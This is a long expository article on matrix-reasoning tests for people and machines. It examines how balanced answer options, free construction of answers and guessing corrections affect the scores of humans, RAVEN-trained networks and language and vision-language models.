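Pallentin and colleagues designed the Heidelberg Figural Matrices Test (HeiQ) so that counting features across the options would not reveal the answer. The test has 24 problems with two rules and 24 with three. In one three-rule problem, the correct figure is a hexagon with a certain pattern inside and an arrow pointing to the upper left. The eight options include every combination of right and wrong values for shape, pattern and arrow. Four options are therefore hexagons and four are circles, the correct pattern and the correct arrow also appear four times each, and every pair of features appears equally often. I-RAVEN's attribute bisection tree produces the same arrangement.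 The psychologists Louis Guttman and I. M. Schlesinger proposed building distractors this way in 1967, more than fifty years before I-RAVEN.

The final sample of 683 people solved 63% of the two-rule problems and 49% of the three-rule ones. Among 76 people who also took Raven's Advanced test, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.81, which is good evidence that HeiQ measures much the same ability. The correlation also suggests that counting had little influence on these people's Raven scores, because heavy reliance on it should have weakened the agreement with a test on which counting doesn't work.

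The evidence that HeiQ is the better test is weaker. In nearly the same group, final school grades had a correlation of 0.49 with HeiQ and 0.38 with Raven's test (ignoring the minus signs, since lower numbers are better grades in Germany). The difference is barely statistically significant, and only in a one-sided significance test, where the researcher assumes in advance which of the two should do better.

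As in I-RAVEN, a wrong answer suggests which rules a person has found. Pallentin and colleagues therefore scored each rule separately across the whole test and compared these scores with school grades. Among people under 24, the ordinary score explained 23% of the variation in grades. Adding the rule scores raised this to 29%, or 27% after correcting for the number of scores.

These rule scores can overstate how well people understood a rule, because half of the options in a three-rule problem show any given rule correctly. People got the equivalent of XOR right 62% of the time, but random guessing on three-rule problems would give 50%. People who find two of three rules can still benefit from guessing the third on HeiQ, as Pallentin and colleagues acknowledge.

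The newer matRiks package generates matrices and their answer options for human tests. Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* that it builds distractors from the errors people commonly make on Raven's tests. They want each distractor to resemble the correct answer, so that only someone who has applied the rules can tell them apart. RAVEN's near misses had a similar purpose, but they made it possible to find the answer from the options alone. Epifania and colleagues plan to validate the resulting tests in a later step, and counting votes on the generated options would be an easy addition to it.

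### Adding "none of these"

Some tests let people reject every figure. Helmlinger, Sommer and colleagues (2020), in *Programming experience associated with neural efficiency during figural reasoning*, used matrix problems from INSBAT 2, an intelligence test common in German-speaking countries. Each problem has six options, one of which is that none of the others is correct. A person who has eliminated all the figures but one still has to decide whether the last is correct or only better than the others, as in accept-or-reject scoring.

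Helmlinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which these problems measured general intelligence about as well as Raven's test does. Features that the designers deliberately built into the problems explained 91.8% of the differences in difficulty, which suggests that accidental features of the options have little influence on difficulty. But this evidence concerns the problems as a whole. Testing the effect of the extra option would require comparing the same problems with and without it.

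The same limitation applies to a test in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* (2025). Each of its 26 problems has a 4×4 grid and nine options: the correct figure, seven distractors and "no alternative correct." Scores correlated at 0.53 with Raven's Advanced test among 64 people and at 0.30 with mathematics grades among 331. These correlations may be too low, because the participants came from schools and clubs for the gifted, and many had top marks on the other measures. If the correct figure is always present, as this list of options implies, the last option is never right, and anyone who notices this can rule it out.

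Including problems where "none" is right would prevent that, but solvers could still find the answer by counting. Suppose a designer removes (3,1,7) from the RAVEN-style answer set. Among the seven distractors, shape 3 still appears four times, and size 1 and color 7 appear five times each. A solver who counts would look for (3,1,7), not find it, and correctly choose "none."

### Building the answer

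A test can also have no answer options. In DESIGMA, which Nicolas Becker and Frank Spinath published in 2014, people build the missing figure on a computer. *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions* (Weber, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) describes the construction kit, which has six groups of four symbols. Each rule in a problem governs one group. Clicking a symbol puts it in the empty cell, and clicking it again removes it.

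The 24 symbols allow 2²⁴ different answers, or about 16.8 million, so blind guessing almost never works. Partial knowledge also helps much less than it does with answer options. Someone who has found every rule but one, and guesses which of the last four symbols to include, has one chance in 16 of being right, compared with one in two for someone missing one rule on a three-rule HeiQ problem.

*Preventing Response Elimination Strategies Improves the Convergent Validity of Figural Matrices* (Becker, Schmitz and colleagues, 2016) compared three versions of the same 38 problems. One had no answer options, and the other two had different kinds of distractors, which the paper calls conceptual and perceptual. The last two rows give correlations with separate tests of intelligence and working memory.

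| | No options | Conceptual distractors | Perceptual distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems solved | 44% | 54% | 58% |
| Two-rule problems solved | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| Five-rule problems solved | 22% | 37% | 57% |
| Correlation with intelligence | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with working memory | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The version without options correlated most strongly with both tests. But for intelligence, only its difference from the version with conceptual distractors was statistically significant. The gap between 0.61 and 0.53 could easily be due to chance, especially as the reported statistics imply only about 30 people per group. The type of distractor may therefore matter as much as whether a test has options.

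In Becker and colleagues' study, people working without answer options solved less than half as many five-rule problems as two-rule problems. With perceptual distractors, they did about equally well on both, so something in the options was evidently making up for rules they had missed. The study had only two five-rule problems, and its results don't identify the shortcut people used. CoPINet showed a similar effect on RAVEN, where it did no worse on the split layouts, whose extra rules make the vote clearer.

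DESIGMA is a commercial product, but the Open Matrices Item Bank offers 220 problems of the same type for free. In *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank*, Koch, Spinath and colleagues (2022) tested them on 2,561 applicants to German medical schools, each of whom received 28. The sets were highly reliable, with an average internal consistency of 0.92, meaning people who did well on some problems in a set tended to do well on the others. That doesn't establish what the problems measure, and Koch and colleagues had no data yet on how the scores relate to other tests or to later achievement.

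*Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices* (Weber, Jelen and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on tests of this type generally correlate at 0.13 to 0.32 with school grades and level of education. HeiQ scores correlated at 0.38 with grades among the 472 people with comparable school qualifications. The participants differ too much for a direct comparison, but these figures give no reason to think that building the answer predicts school success better than choosing from balanced options.

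Pallentin and colleagues prefer answer options because, they argue, building an answer requires more instruction and practice, takes longer, and rules out automatic scoring. The last objection applies to drawings but not to a construction kit, because a program can check whether the person chose the right symbols. The time difference may not be large either. Koch and colleagues' participants averaged 26 minutes for 28 problems, just under a minute each, while people who took HeiQ online without a time limit averaged about 80 seconds per problem. This comparison is rough because the problems and the people differed.

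A construction kit could also help test networks. A network that chose symbols from a kit would give an exact answer, so nobody would have to identify the shapes in a blurred picture.

### What the clicks reveal

A computer can record every click as a person builds an answer. Researchers can use these log files to see how methodically someone works, but not to distinguish constructive matching from elimination, since there are no options to eliminate. Weber, Krieger and colleagues counted rule jumps, meaning switches from the symbols of one rule to those of another, in the records of 198 students. Students who made fewer jumps did better (the correlation between jumps and performance was −0.54). On one two-rule problem, almost all of the 119 students who found both rules worked on one rule at a time.

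In *Log File Times as Indicators of Structured Figural Matrix Processing*, Weber, Koch and colleagues (2025) analyzed how long students paused before starting, between rules and within a rule, apparently using records from the same 198 people. Together, these times explained 24.3% of the variation in scores beyond what total time explained. Among students who worked rule by rule, those who paused for less time between rules tended to score higher. The researchers think people use those pauses to plan the next part of the answer.

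This kind of record can separate people who fail for different reasons. All-or-nothing scoring gives the same zero to someone who solves four of five rules and someone who solves none. In a second group of 169 people, Weber, Krieger and colleagues found that scores giving credit for each rule predicted school grades better than scores counting only complete answers, especially for people with lower scores.

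### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

The same balanced arrangement prevents people from counting and networks from voting. Response elimination differs from a context-blind vote because people have to check the options against the matrix, which they cannot do when it is hidden. A blind test therefore measures how far counting can succeed but does not measure elimination.

Eye tracking has the opposite weakness, because it can make counting look like constructive matching. Someone who only counted would hardly look at the matrix and so would rarely toggle between it and the options, and a low toggle rate is supposed to mean constructive matching. The share of time spent on the matrix would show the difference. In Niebaum and Munakata's study, even six-year-olds spent 63% of their viewing time on the matrix and 37% on the options.

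People also have far less chance to discover the vote, because they don't train on thousands of answer sets and usually don't find out which of their test answers were right. They have to think of counting for themselves. A flaw that does little harm in a test for people can therefore ruin a dataset for networks.

Coaching narrows this difference. *Test Preparation in Figural Matrices Tests* cites earlier findings that preparation can raise scores substantially without changing the underlying ability. Such preparation usually teaches the common rules, but test-takers must still find them in each matrix. Counting would be quicker to teach, and on an unbalanced test it would work even for someone who knew none of the rules.

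## Testing language and vision-language models

A network trained on RAVEN processes tens of thousands of answer sets before it is tested. Researchers usually test a general-purpose language model without any such training. They put a matrix in the prompt and mark the model's reply. The model gets no feedback that could teach it to vote, much like a person taking Raven's test. However, Camposampiero and colleagues point out that I-RAVEN's test problems and solutions are freely available online, so the model may have been trained on them.

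### Text or pictures, options or none

The prompt can give the matrix as text or as a picture. The text version uses numbers like the triples in the running example, so the model doesn't have to recognize any shapes. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can take the picture. Hersche and colleagues chose text because vision-language models had consistently done worse with pictures.

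The researcher must also decide whether to show the options. If the prompt lists all eight, the model can compare them, which makes this a kind of joint scoring. If the prompt leaves them out, the model has to predict the missing panel, and a program picks the option that shares the most attribute values with the prediction. The model then can't find the answer by comparing the options, although the program must still choose one of them.

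In 2023, Hu, Storks and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 by reading out the probabilities it assigned to pieces of text. A researcher can use such probabilities to score each candidate without showing the model the others. Hersche and colleagues could not repeat this because users had lost access to that version of GPT-3 and the probabilities were unavailable for its successors.

They compared the two remaining methods on 500 I-RAVEN problems with a single central object, using OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 70B.

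| Prompt | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Options listed, model picks one | 56.0% | 22.8% |
| Options hidden, model predicts the whole panel | 74.8% | 79.0% |
| Options hidden, one attribute per prompt | 91.4% | 83.2% |
| The same, with a majority vote over seven replies | 93.2% | 84.8% |

Listing the options lowered both scores, Llama's by 56 points. When the options were hidden, a program made the final comparison, so the gap suggests that Llama could often work out most of the panel but failed to find it in a list. The two models evidently did not benefit from seeing the options, though I-RAVEN's balanced sets would have given them little to exploit.

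Hersche and colleagues left out the layouts with several objects partly because of a different shortcut. GPT-3's accuracy on the 2×2 and 3×3 layouts had stayed high when it was given only the last row of the matrix, so it could not have been applying a rule inferred from the rows above. Balancing the answer options does not affect this shortcut.

### Scoring 77% without arithmetic

The same group built I-RAVEN-X to test whether a model that handles small matrices can apply the same rules to longer rows and larger numbers. It keeps I-RAVEN's four rules, single central object and balanced options, but lengthens each row from three panels to ten and allows up to 1,000 values per attribute.

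Arithmetic was the weak point. In one row, GPT-4 was given the values 611, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 551 and 0. The rule was subtraction, so the tenth value should have been 611 − 2 − 551 = 58, but GPT-4 answered 352. With 1,000 possible values, Llama-3 70B got only 0.4% of the arithmetic values right, yet it scored 74.2% on whole problems.

The rules and the options together explain how both figures can be true. The generator picks the rules for size and color at random from all four, so each follows the arithmetic rule a quarter of the time. It picks shape's rule at random from the other three. If a solver applies the other three rules perfectly but can't do arithmetic at all, its prediction for an arithmetic attribute will almost never match any of the options, so that attribute doesn't help the program choose between them. In a balanced set, each attribute has two values, each appearing four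 times, so one useless attribute leaves two options tied for the most matches and two useless attributes leave four.

| Attributes that follow the arithmetic rule | Share of problems | Options tied | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9/16 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6/16 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1/16 | 4 | 1/4 |

The expected score is

9/16 + 6/16 × 1/2 + 1/16 × 1/4 = 49/64 ≈ 76.6%.

This assumes that the program breaks ties at random or, equivalently, takes the first of the tied options in a shuffled list. Hersche and colleagues do not mention ties when they describe the matching step. But if ties counted as failures, a solver without arithmetic could not score above 56%, and Llama scored far higher.

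Extending the calculation to a solver that gets some share *a* of the arithmetic values right gives an expected score of ((7 + *a*)/8)². This can be compared with both models' results at all three ranges of values.

| Model | Number of possible values | Arithmetic values correct | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 50 | 1.5% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100 | 2.6% | 77.1% | 73.0% |
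| Llama-3 70B | 1,000 | 0.4% | 76.7% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 30.4% | 83.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 25.1% | 82.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 | 1,000 | 8.4% | 78.4% | 76.6% |

The actual scores are all slightly lower, by at most about four points, as one would expect if the models also made occasional mistakes with the other rules. This close fit suggests that arithmetic accounts for most of the errors and that lucky ties account for much of the score. Without ties, Llama would have scored at most about 56% with 1,000 values, because it could have solved only the problems that needed no arithmetic.

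Neither model used an answer-set shortcut, because neither saw the options. The twenty extra points come from partial solutions, which often score as correct when the options are balanced. For models that have mastered the other three rules, the bottom of the scale is therefore 76.6%, not 12.5%.

### When reasoning models choose from the list

Camposampiero and colleagues later gave the same problems to OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, two early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. This time the prompt included the answer options.

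In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) explain the change. In early trials, the reasoning models sometimes found real relations in a matrix that were not among the test's rules, such as a pattern in the binary forms of the numbers. Listing the options steers a model back toward the intended rules without naming them. This is a fair reason, and it recalls Barrett and colleagues' point that an ingenious solver can justify almost any completion.

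However, the change also raises the arithmetic scores. A model that has to produce a number between 0 and 999 will almost never guess correctly, but one that picks from I-RAVEN-X's list can guess the arithmetic attribute half the time, because four of the eight options have the correct value. If a model picking from the list works out a share x of the arithmetic values and guesses the rest, its measured accuracy is x + (1 − x)/2, so x is twice the measured accuracy minus one.

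| Model | I-RAVEN, measured | I-RAVEN, without guesses | I-RAVEN-X, measured | I-RAVEN-X, without guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, medium effort | 74.4% | 49% | 60.8% | 22% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.1% | 72% | 60.1% | 20% |
| R1 | 74.8% | 50% | 65.8% | 32% |

(The I-RAVEN-X figures are for 1,000 possible values. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much working the model writes out.)

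Camposampiero and colleagues report that arithmetic accuracy fell from 80.5% to 63.0% for the reasoning models and from 59.3% to 4.4% for GPT-4 and Llama. Only the reasoning models' scores include a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Corrected for guessing, their accuracy fell from 61% to 26%. This correction raises their relative loss from about a fifth to more than half, though they still outperform GPT-4 and Llama on the harder problems.

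The same caution applies to the whole-problem scores. At medium effort, o3-mini scored 81.0% on the hardest version and R1 scored 82.8%, only four and six points more, respectively, than a solver that used no arithmetic would get.

The group also tested whether the two models could cope with imperfect information. One version added ten attributes with random values to every panel. R1 still scored 77.0%, almost exactly the score expected with no arithmetic ability, and its measured arithmetic accuracy was 53.6%, close to guessing. Another version kept these attributes and also replaced each number with a set of probabilities spread over neighboring values. The scores fell to 17.0% for o3-mini and 23.2% for R1, not far above chance, and their arithmetic accuracies of 41.1% and 45.3% were no better than guessing. ARLC, a program that the group designed for such matrices, scored 88.0% in its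 best run, so the problems were still solvable.

Both reasoning models date from early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The effect of the options does not depend on the model, though, because any test that lists balanced options gives the same 50% chance of guessing each varying attribute correctly.

### The same problems with and without options

Comparing o3-mini with GPT-4 mixes a change of model with a change of format. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, kept the problems the same and changed only the format. Their text matrices contain short strings of characters, with one rule for the rows and another for the columns. For example, the strings might get two characters longer at each step along a row, while a column rule requires every string to start with a digit.

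The model either picks from eight strings or writes its own string without being shown any options. In the second format, a program accepts any string that satisfies all the stored rules for the missing cell. Marking answers this way is much easier with text than with pictures, and it doesn't penalize a model for a correct answer that the test-maker did not think of.

| Solver | Eight options | No options |
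|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Nine people | 43.0% | 44.4% |

Each model attempted 200 problems, and each person attempted 15 in each format. GPT-5's gain without options could be due to chance, but the other two models' losses are too large to be explained that way.

Lucky guesses explain only part of those losses. If Claude Sonnet 4 could solve 38.5% of the problems and guessed among eight options on the rest, it would score about 46% with options, ten points below its actual score. By the same calculation, Grok 4 Fast would score about 61%, eight points below its actual score. The options must also have helped in another way, perhaps by letting the models eliminate strings that broke a rule they had found. Checking a string may also be easier for them than writing one.

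The researchers had turned off reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast, which otherwise ran out of space before answering. GPT-5, which did reason before answering, was the only one that did no worse without options. In a separate comparison of four models, turning reasoning off improved scores when the options were listed but had no consistent effect when they were hidden. Haznitrama and colleagues suspect that the distractors confuse a model during long reasoning. With so few models, it is hard to separate the effect of options from that of reasoning.

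The study also does not rule out that a solver could find the correct string by looking for the one that most resembles the rest. The program makes its distractors by altering the correct string, for example by swapping two neighboring characters, putting a forbidden character in an important position, or adding a character. If the correct string were 2479, the distractors might include 4279, A479 and 24795. Each of these is one change away from 2479 and two changes away from the other two. The correct string is then at the center of the set, as the correct figure is in RAVEN.

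Haznitrama and colleagues' picture problems raise the same doubt. They took 140 problems from RAVEN, citing the original dataset, and put each matrix and all eight of its options into a single image, which gives a model all the information it needs for the vote. The results don't show that any model voted, but using I-RAVEN, which has the same matrices with balanced options, would have removed the doubt.

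The researchers also tried adding hints about which patterns to consider, which bears on the worry that a model without answer options may look for the wrong kind of pattern. The hints had no statistically significant average effect in any format, so for these problems at least, the main difficulty was probably not guessing what the test-maker had in mind.

### The newest results on pictures

More recently, in *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) tested 21 vision-language models on 1,391 multiple-choice puzzles of five types. These include 141 matrices of geometric shapes and 146 of real-world objects and scenes, all presented as pictures.

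| Solver | Matrices of shapes | Matrices of objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 85.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.3% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.1% | 86.3% |
| Average of 17 other models | 28.9% | 46.0% |
| People | 88.3% | 96.7% |

The first three models were the newest the researchers tested from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The others include GPT-5.2, which scored 44.0% on the shapes. Guessing would probably score about 25%, since the researchers describe an average of 26.8% on all the abstract puzzles as near chance. Most of the models therefore did little better than guessing on shapes, while the best one came close to the human score.

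The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort and people is too small to mean much, because the human figure comes from only 60 answers and has a margin of error of about eight points. The drop from medium to high effort is seven puzzles in a single run, and the researchers do not treat it as evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy.

Older findings about these models have quickly become outdated. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026), a study of visual reasoning in Turkish, cites a collection of 2,710 abstract puzzles on which even state-of-the-art models performed close to chance. The best models now perform clearly better than chance on VRIQ's matrices.

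OpenAI's o3 also scored higher when it could crop, enlarge and rotate the image and run its own code. Its score rose from 35.5% to 46.8% on the shape matrices and from 62.3% to 75.3% on the matrices of objects. Some of the failures without tools may therefore have come from misreading the picture, although running code can also help with the reasoning.

The high scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, some of the shape puzzles are altered versions of items from public aptitude and civil-service tests, so a model may have been trained on similar items. Second, the researchers describe a check for giveaway options only for the puzzles with real-world images. A person reviewing one puzzle at a time can notice an option that looks out of place, but would find it much harder to see a weak pattern spread across a hundred answer sets.

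### Right answers after wrong descriptions

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested whether models fail because they misread the picture or because they reason badly. They took 209 of the puzzles with real-world images, 98 of them matrices, and asked five models to describe each puzzle before solving it. Another model then judged whether each description matched one that people had checked, and its judgments agreed with human judgments 92.8% of the time.

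The researchers report each model's accuracy on the puzzles it described correctly. Subtracting these from the totals gives its accuracy on the rest.

| Model | Puzzles described correctly | Right answers among those | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 25 | 52% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 130 | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 193 | 91% | 2 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 91% | 27 of 30 |
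| GPT-5.6 Sol | 177 | 88% | 28 of 32 |

The two small models did no better than chance when their descriptions were wrong, as one would expect if their answers depended on the picture. The two newest models did just as well with a wrong description as with a correct one.

The most likely explanation is that the newest models extracted more information from the matrix than they included in their descriptions. The researchers warn that a description can fail the check and still contain enough to solve the puzzle, and that a reasoning model may do much of its reasoning before it writes the description. But a model that could pick the right option without reading the matrix would produce the same pattern. The only way to tell these explanations apart is to hide the matrix and see whether the score falls to chance.

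### Answering without the question

Researchers have run that check on many other multiple-choice tests. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone. They then tested it on answer sets it had not trained on, so the experiment is the same kind as those with blind networks on RAVEN and PGM.

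| Test | Chance level | Score from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25% | 93% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 10% | 41% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |

On MMMU-Pro, the model had neither the question nor the image and still chose correctly about half the time.

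Attempts to remove these shortcuts have not always worked. In the original TruthfulQA, a solver could do well by choosing the odd one out of several options, so its makers released a version with only one wrong option per question. Chandak and colleagues' model, trained on the options alone, still reached 83% on that version. GoldenSwag is a subset of an older test, HellaSwag, chosen partly because models scored lower on it when prompted with the options alone. After training on the options, Chandak and colleagues' model scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, where it reached 87%. The prompting check had not detected the pattern that the model learned in training, much as some blind networks did not learn the pattern in RAVEN's answer sets.

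Adding distractors can also make a leak worse. MMLU has four options per question. MMLU-Pro has ten, and a language model wrote the additional ones. The score from the options alone was 14 points above chance on MMLU and 31 points above on MMLU-Pro. The additional options lowered the chance level but did not make the correct answer harder to identify.

These scores measure what a model can learn from thousands of answer sets. A language model normally takes a test without that training, so it has less information to use. Qwen3-4B scored 23% when it was prompted with MMLU-Pro's options without this training, compared with 41% after training. The 23% score is still more than twice the chance level, so even a model without this training can get some information from the options.

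Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, citing a 2024 paper by Balepur and Rudinger, that a model able to answer from the options alone need not do so when it also has the question. Their own observations suggest that models use the options in a more ordinary way. The models typically worked out an answer first. If it matched none of the options, they tried again or went through the options one by one. This resembles a person who starts with constructive matching and falls back on elimination.

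### Comparing the choice with a free answer

Chandak and colleagues also measured how well different scoring methods agree with a direct check of a model's own answers. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They chose these problems because a program can reliably check free-form answers to them.

Their measure of agreement is Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

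π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 when two methods agree on every problem and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

| Way of scoring | Agreement with the direct check (π) |
|---|---|
| The model picks from a list of options | 0.26 |
| The model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| The option to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer | 0.07 |
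| A large model judges the free answer without knowing the correct one | 0.72 |
| A small model compares the free answer with the correct one | 0.97 |

In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice result disagreed with the direct check, the model picked the right option for a problem it could not solve unaided. It could have done so through a flaw in the options, by elimination, or by luck.

Accept-or-reject scoring, the stricter method, did better but still agreed poorly with a direct check of the model's free answers against the correct ones. The two methods gave similar accuracies, about 50% and 52% respectively. At these accuracies, chance agreement is about 0.5, so a π of 0.43 means that they agreed on only about 71% of the problems. Accept-or-reject scoring must have passed the model on many problems the model could not solve and failed it on many it could. Recognizing a correct answer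 is a different skill from producing one, even when the average scores are similar.

The results do not carry over directly to matrices. Free answers work well on MATH because each problem states exactly what it asks for. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions when they turned MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (a set of difficult science questions) into free-answer tests, because many were too vague or had several correct answers without the options. A matrix can have the same problem, as when the reasoning models found patterns in binary. Marking answers against the generator's rules doesn't fully solve this, because it would still reject an answer based on a valid rule the generator did not use.

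When a model answers with a picture, scoring the answer also requires working out what the model drew. *TACIT Benchmark* has a version of each task in which the model produces an image and a program checks it, with no human or language model as judge. The paper lists RAVEN as having no such version.

### The missing test on matrices

None of the studies that tested these models on matrices includes in its main results a score with the matrix hidden. It is therefore unclear how much a current model could gain from the answer options alone, whether or not it actually does.

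The check would be easy to run on the 140 RAVEN problems that Haznitrama and colleagues used. A researcher could erase the matrix from each image, leave the eight options, and ask the model to choose. Guessing would score 12.5%, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. A model that used the vote on one problem in four and guessed on the rest would score about 34%, far too high to be luck. Repeating the test with I-RAVEN's options should bring the score back to about 12.5%.

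VRIQ's matrices would be harder to check. Prompting a model with the options alone would be easy, but training one on them, as Chandak and colleagues did, would require splitting the 141 shape puzzles in half. About 70 puzzles are far too few for learning a subtle pattern, and a test on the other 70 would have a standard error of about five points. The string matrices don't have this problem because a program generates them and could make thousands more.

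A high score with the matrix hidden would show that a model can use the options, but not that it does so when it can see the matrix. A researcher could test this by giving the same model the complete problems from RAVEN and from I-RAVEN. I-RAVEN's options are easier for a solver who makes small mistakes, so a model that reasons from the matrix should score at least as well on I-RAVEN. A clearly higher score on RAVEN would be a strong sign that the model was voting.

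## What a score on a repaired test shows

Some networks now solve almost every problem in I-RAVEN. *Johnny* (Song and Yuan, 2025) reports 99.6% for the network of the same name and lists three earlier networks above 98%. Johnny scores each candidate separately and I-RAVEN's candidates are balanced, so the network cannot have reached its score by picking the candidate that shares the most features with the others.

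Lucky guesses cannot explain Johnny's high score either. Even if it guessed correctly on half the problems where it missed a rule, it could have missed a rule in at most 0.8% of all problems. Some networks can also identify the rules. *DIO* (2025) describes one, trained with rule labels, that does so at least 99.8% of the time in I-RAVEN's left-right and nested layouts.

I-RAVEN has only four rules, and a network trains on thousands of examples of each. It may have learned to look for only those four patterns, in which case it would fail on a fifth. To find out, researchers test networks on problems that differ from the training problems in a controlled way.

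### Familiar ideas in new forms

Odouard and Mitchell chose two concepts from RAVEN, sameness and progression, and made new problems about each by hand. They gave these problems to MRNet and SCL, the two networks they had trained on RAVEN.

| Network | RAVEN test (10,000 problems) | Sameness (210 problems) | Progression (80 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

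Odouard and Mitchell found that both networks succeeded when every attribute stayed constant along the rows, and when only color did. Both failed when only number and shape stayed constant, and when the inner object in each panel always had the same shape as the outer one. SCL could follow a progression in the number of sides or in the size of an outer figure, but not one in the number of objects, although RAVEN's grid layouts include progressions in number.

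Neither network compares candidates, so moving from RAVEN to the new problems could not have deprived either one of a shortcut based on comparing them. The new distractors could still have been harder, which alone can lower a network's score. Some of the new problems may also have used attributes that are noise in RAVEN, since Odouard and Mitchell include an object's angle among the attributes that can stay constant. Ignoring rotation is correct on RAVEN, so a network that learned to do so there could fail such problems.

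With only 80 problems, the standard error is more than five percentage points, so MRNet's scores on the two concepts are not clearly different. The drops from the RAVEN scores are several times the standard error. However, the problems about each concept are variations on one another, so a network that can't handle one kind of variation may fail a whole group of them. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the standard error.

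Odouard and Mitchell present their study as an illustration of a method. They expected people to find the problems fairly easy but had not tested anyone. The study gives good evidence that a RAVEN score overestimates how well these two networks handle sameness and progression in general. However, every score is far above the 12.5% chance level, so the networks may have learned something general.

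### Rules missing from training

Li tested unfamiliar rules more directly by leaving progression out of I-RAVEN's training problems in one experiment and both progression and arithmetic in a second. The models were a transformer given the problems as text and two networks given the pictures, CoPINet and DCNet. DCNet also contrasts the candidates with one another and compares the completed third row with the two rows above.

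| Model | One rule removed: familiar rules | One rule removed: missing rule | Two rules removed: familiar rules | Two rules removed: missing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text transformer | 92.6% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 31.5% |
| CoPINet | 58.5% | 30.3% | 72.8% | 16.1% |
| DCNet | 56.9% | 36.4% | 77.4% | 23.9% |

Because balanced options reward partial solutions, the transformer's 47.0% does not mean that it worked out progression in nearly half the problems.

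Progression could also be harder than the other rules, even for a model trained on it. Li does not report a control in which the same models are trained on all four rules and tested on the same progression problems. Difficulty probably explains little of the transformer's 46-point gap, since other networks solve more than 95% of I-RAVEN after training on every rule. Difficulty may matter more for CoPINet, which scored only 46.1% on I-RAVEN even with the full training set.

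CoPINet and DCNet did better on familiar rules when two rules were missing than when one was. Li suggests that this was because the remaining problems were simpler. It may also be because the two remaining rules, constant and distribute three, always repeat a value from the matrix, so a network could learn to favor candidates with values already in the matrix without telling the two rules apart. This shortcut would often fail under progression or arithmetic. CoPINet's score of 16.1% on the missing rules fits this explanation, though Li's results don't establish what the network learned.

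Li gives one figure for each condition and does not report how much it varies between training runs, so small differences in the table are unreliable. The gaps between familiar and missing rules are larger, ranging from 20 to 62 points.

### PGM's other regimes

PGM tests the same thing on a much larger scale. The table gives scores for MRNet, from Małkiński and Mańdziuk, and for a basic version of Johnny, from Song and Yuan. The last column gives Johnny's scores when its training also included labels naming the rules in each problem.

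| Regime | MRNet | Johnny | Johnny with rule labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 93.4% | 97.9% | Not given |
| Interpolation | 68.1% | 81.0% | 92.2% |
| New pairs of triples | 55.3% | 45.1% | 98.0% |
| New pairs of attributes | 38.4% | 29.3% | 98.0% |
| New rules about line type | 30.1% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
| New triples | 25.9% | 23.1% | 28.5% |
| Extrapolation | 19.2% | 18.7% | 13.0% |
| New rules about shape color | 16.9% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

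MRNet scores 93.4% in the neutral regime but only 19.2% on extrapolation. A network that was not given the matrix scored 14.1% on extrapolation. Johnny scores higher than MRNet in the neutral regime but not on extrapolation.

PGM also has the control that Li's study lacks, because each regime's validation problems resemble its training problems. In the extrapolation regime, one version of SCL solved 99.1% of the validation problems and 19.8% of the test problems. In the regime that tests new rules about shape color, it solved 98.3% and 12.6%. Its validation scores indicate that it had mastered problems like those it was trained on.

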